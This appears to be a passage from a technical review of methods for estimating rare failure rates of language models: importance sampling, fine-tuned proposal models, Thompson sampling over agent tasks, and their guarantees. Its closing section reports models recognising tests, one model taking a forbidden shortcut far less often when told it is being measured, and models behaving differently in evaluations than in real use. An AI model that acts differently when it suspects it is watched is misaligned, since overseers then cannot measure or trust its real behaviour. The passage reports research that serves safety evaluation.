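The table shows how many times more questions uniform random testing needed than the method to reach an equally narrow confidence interval, when 10% of the method's draws were nominal.

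| Model and template | Smallest K tested | Saving | Largest K tested | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, template 0 | 4 | 3.7 | 16 | 16.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, template 7 | 8 | 2.9 | 24 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 4 | 1.1 | 16 | 156 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 4 | 4 | 1.1 | 16 | 1.0 |

Voting over more of the model's answers usually helps because it removes occasional errors and leaves the systematic ones. It also changes what the test measures, since a user who asks only once may face a different failure probability.

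If a share s of the failures is spread evenly over the nominal distribution, no proposal can save much more than a factor of 1/s. For gpt-oss-20b on the juggling question, 18% of the failures fall outside the worst value, which would limit the saving to 5.6-fold if they were evenly spread. The measured savings were 4.5- to 5.4-fold, depending on the share of nominal draws. The 156-fold saving is possible only if less than 1% of the failures are evenly spread.

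A tester with a new model should expect somewhat smaller savings. The researchers report the best combinations of settings among those whose intervals had the right coverage. They checked coverage against a reference value from a billion simulated random tests, which a tester would not have. They also count the adaptation tests as part of the estimate. Counting them separately would reduce the savings by up to half.

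The experiment tested the estimator on the models' stored answers, 16 to 40 for each version of a question. A tester could run all 100,000 versions, so the method becomes necessary only when a template has too many versions to run them all.

The estimates can distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On template 0 with K = 16, the failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math. Where a model had no failures in a million tests, the upper limit on its failure rate was 0.00053%. For that template, this meets the "five nines" standard of 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of at most 0.001%.

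### Sampling outputs for one prompt

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* keeps the prompt fixed and estimates f(x). The proposal is a copy of the model with its parameters slightly altered to make the event more common. An output's importance weight is the product, over its tokens, of the original model's probability of each token divided by the copy's.

The copy learns from a graded signal, such as the average log-probability of a target word. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model, and the program strengthens this penalty when the observed weights become too uneven. After training, the copy stays fixed and produces new outputs for the weighted estimate.

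The researchers tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. In most events, a particular token appeared in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. Others required several tokens together or a high score from a simple profanity classifier.

The single-token events are harmless, but they let the researchers check the estimates. At each position in an ordinary output, they recorded the probability that the target token would come next, and they summed these probabilities until the target appeared or the output ended. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability of the event, and every output contributes even if the target never appears. For the rarest events, the reference values had relative standard errors of about 1%.

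The goal was for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. For ten GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ and outputs of 50 tokens, this took about 1,100 weighted outputs on average, compared with 92 million random ones, an 84,000-fold reduction. Computing time, including the time to train the copy, fell about 950-fold.

Training uses 38,400 outputs per event, so it isn't worthwhile for common events. The table shows four of the multi-token events on GPT-2, with outputs of ten tokens.

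| Words that must appear | Probability | Random outputs needed | Weighted outputs needed | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in this order | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| "a", "the", "king", in this order | 0.000030 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in this order | 0.0000013 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 0.0000037 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |

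For the first event, the method took about 59 times as much computing time as random testing. Events that can happen in any order are harder because the copy has to cover more ways of producing them.

A factor of ten is a loose standard, and the random-sampling budgets in the table are all about 3/p, just enough for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. But even with a limit of about a factor of three, the average reduction in computing time was more than 800-fold for single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2.

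### Outputs that the altered model misses

The altered copy can produce many failures and still miss some of the ways in which the original model fails. The researchers call this *under-coverage*. They split the variance of one weighted score, divided by p², into two parts:

(1 − r)/r + χ²/r

Here p is the probability of the event for the fixed prompt, and r is the share of the copy's outputs in which the event occurs. The chi-squared divergence χ² is zero if the copy produces the different forms of the event in the same proportions as the original model, and grows as the proportions differ more.

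Suppose a failure can take two forms, each with probability 10⁻⁷. The copy produces the first form in 20% of its outputs but leaves the second at 10⁻⁷. A thousand outputs then contain about 200 failures of the first form, each with weight 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁷, half the true value. The first part of the variance is 4 and the second part is about 2.5 million. If the tester drew one failure of the second form, its weight of 1 would raise the estimate to about 0.001, 5,000 times the true value.

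As in the driver's lopsided campaign, the observed weights do not show whether the sample has missed some kinds of output, a limitation the researchers accept. Training can make the problem worse because, with each update, the next outputs are drawn from the copy, so the kinds it neglects become harder to find.

The training signal therefore has to reward every form of the failure. A signal that is too broad wastes some tests on safe outputs, but one that is too narrow leaves part of p out of the estimate. The penalty for departing from the original model can limit how much the copy concentrates on a few outputs, but it can't recover a form of the failure that the signal doesn't reward.

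### Finding costly failures with few trials

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) aims to find as many harmful failures as possible with a small budget. It uses 70 airline tasks from τ-bench, such as booking or cancelling a flight, and 824 recorded trials in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. Each task has an impact score from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for an action that can't be undone.

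Their program chooses tasks by *Thompson sampling*, which SAVME also used to pick scenario values in a driving simulator. The program randomly draws a failure probability for each task, multiplies it by the task's impact score, and runs the task with the highest product. Another version also predicts failure from features of the task, such as whether it involves a payment.

The program replayed the recorded trials instead of running new ones. The table shows the total impact of the failures found, as a percentage of the maximum possible with the same number of trials.

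| How the program chooses tasks | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task in turn | 25% | 37% | 81% |
| Impact times observed failure rate, with 10% random choices | 82% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | 90% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with task features | 86% | 90% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, the best version found 3.5 times as much impact as testing each task in turn. A much simpler rule did almost as well, so most of the gain came from using impact scores and past results at all.

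Failures were common in this test. The reported figures imply that about 42% of trials failed when the program took each task in turn. The best version found about 44 failures in 50 trials, compared with 22. This doubling explains part of the gain, and choosing tasks with higher impact scores explains the rest. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for a failure that happens once in a million trials.

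The method lists failures but does not estimate their probability. It uses no importance weights, and the impact scores and adaptive choices both distort the raw failure rate. It also counts repeated failures on the same task separately, so a high total may come from a few tasks. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a task with few trials has not been shown to be safe.

### Which guarantees carry over

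| | *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* | *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* | Maji and Ghose Chowdhury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Failure probability over all versions of a question | Failure probability for one prompt | List of costly failures |
| Right on average | Yes, if all versions are equally likely | Yes, for the tested model and settings | Not applicable |
| Largest possible weight | 2 to 10 | No fixed limit | No weights |
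| Proof that the proposal converges to a good one | No | No | No |

The importance-sampling identity holds whether a scenario is a gust of wind or a prompt, so it applies unchanged to language models. It also applies to agents that use tools. If a tool responds in the same way to the original model and the copy, the probabilities of its responses cancel in the weights.

The weights for outputs are exact only if the tester knows the token probabilities under the settings users get. A lower *temperature*, for example, makes likely tokens more likely and so changes f(x). A tester who can only send prompts and read the answers can reweight prompts but not outputs.

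A defensive mixture with the original model would limit the importance weights, but it would hardly help find a type of failure with probability 10⁻⁷.

The convergence theorems apply less well here, because ten rounds with a constant step size don't meet the classical conditions and training a neural network is not a convex problem. Researchers have proved bounds on how much reward Thompson sampling loses compared with always making the best choice. With a fixed set of tasks and unlimited trials, it would concentrate on the task with the highest product of impact and failure chance. That suits a search for failures but leaves the other tasks' failure rates poorly measured.

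### When the model suspects a test

All the weighted estimates assume that the model behaves in the test as it does in use. If its failure chance is f_test(x) in the test and f_use(x) in use, the estimate is wrong by

Σ P(x)[f_test(x) − f_use(x)]

Changing the proposal can't remove this error, just as it can't remove the error from wrong nominal probabilities. In the method with the altered copy, the weights correct for any change in how readily the copy responds as if it were being tested. But they only recover the original model's behaviour on the test prompt, so the error remains if that prompt looks like a test.

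Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings.

Models that suspect they are being tested don't necessarily behave differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of the same model, which linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how large the effect is or whether it makes the model look safer or less safe.

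Telling a model that its behaviour is being measured can greatly reduce its failure rate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding a line saying that the environment measures agent behaviour reduced the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. A safety test that had the same effect as that line would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about five.

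Failure estimates can also be too high, because models may behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was measuring changed the results substantially. A wrong description had the opposite effect to a correct one.

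A tester therefore can't assume that a test gives a cautious estimate, or apply one standard correction. The most direct check is to compare failure rates in tests with those in use, which OpenAI has started to track. This is practical for common failures, but if a failure occurs once in a million conversations, measuring its rate in use to within 10% would take about 100 million conversations and a judge that almost never raises a false alarm.
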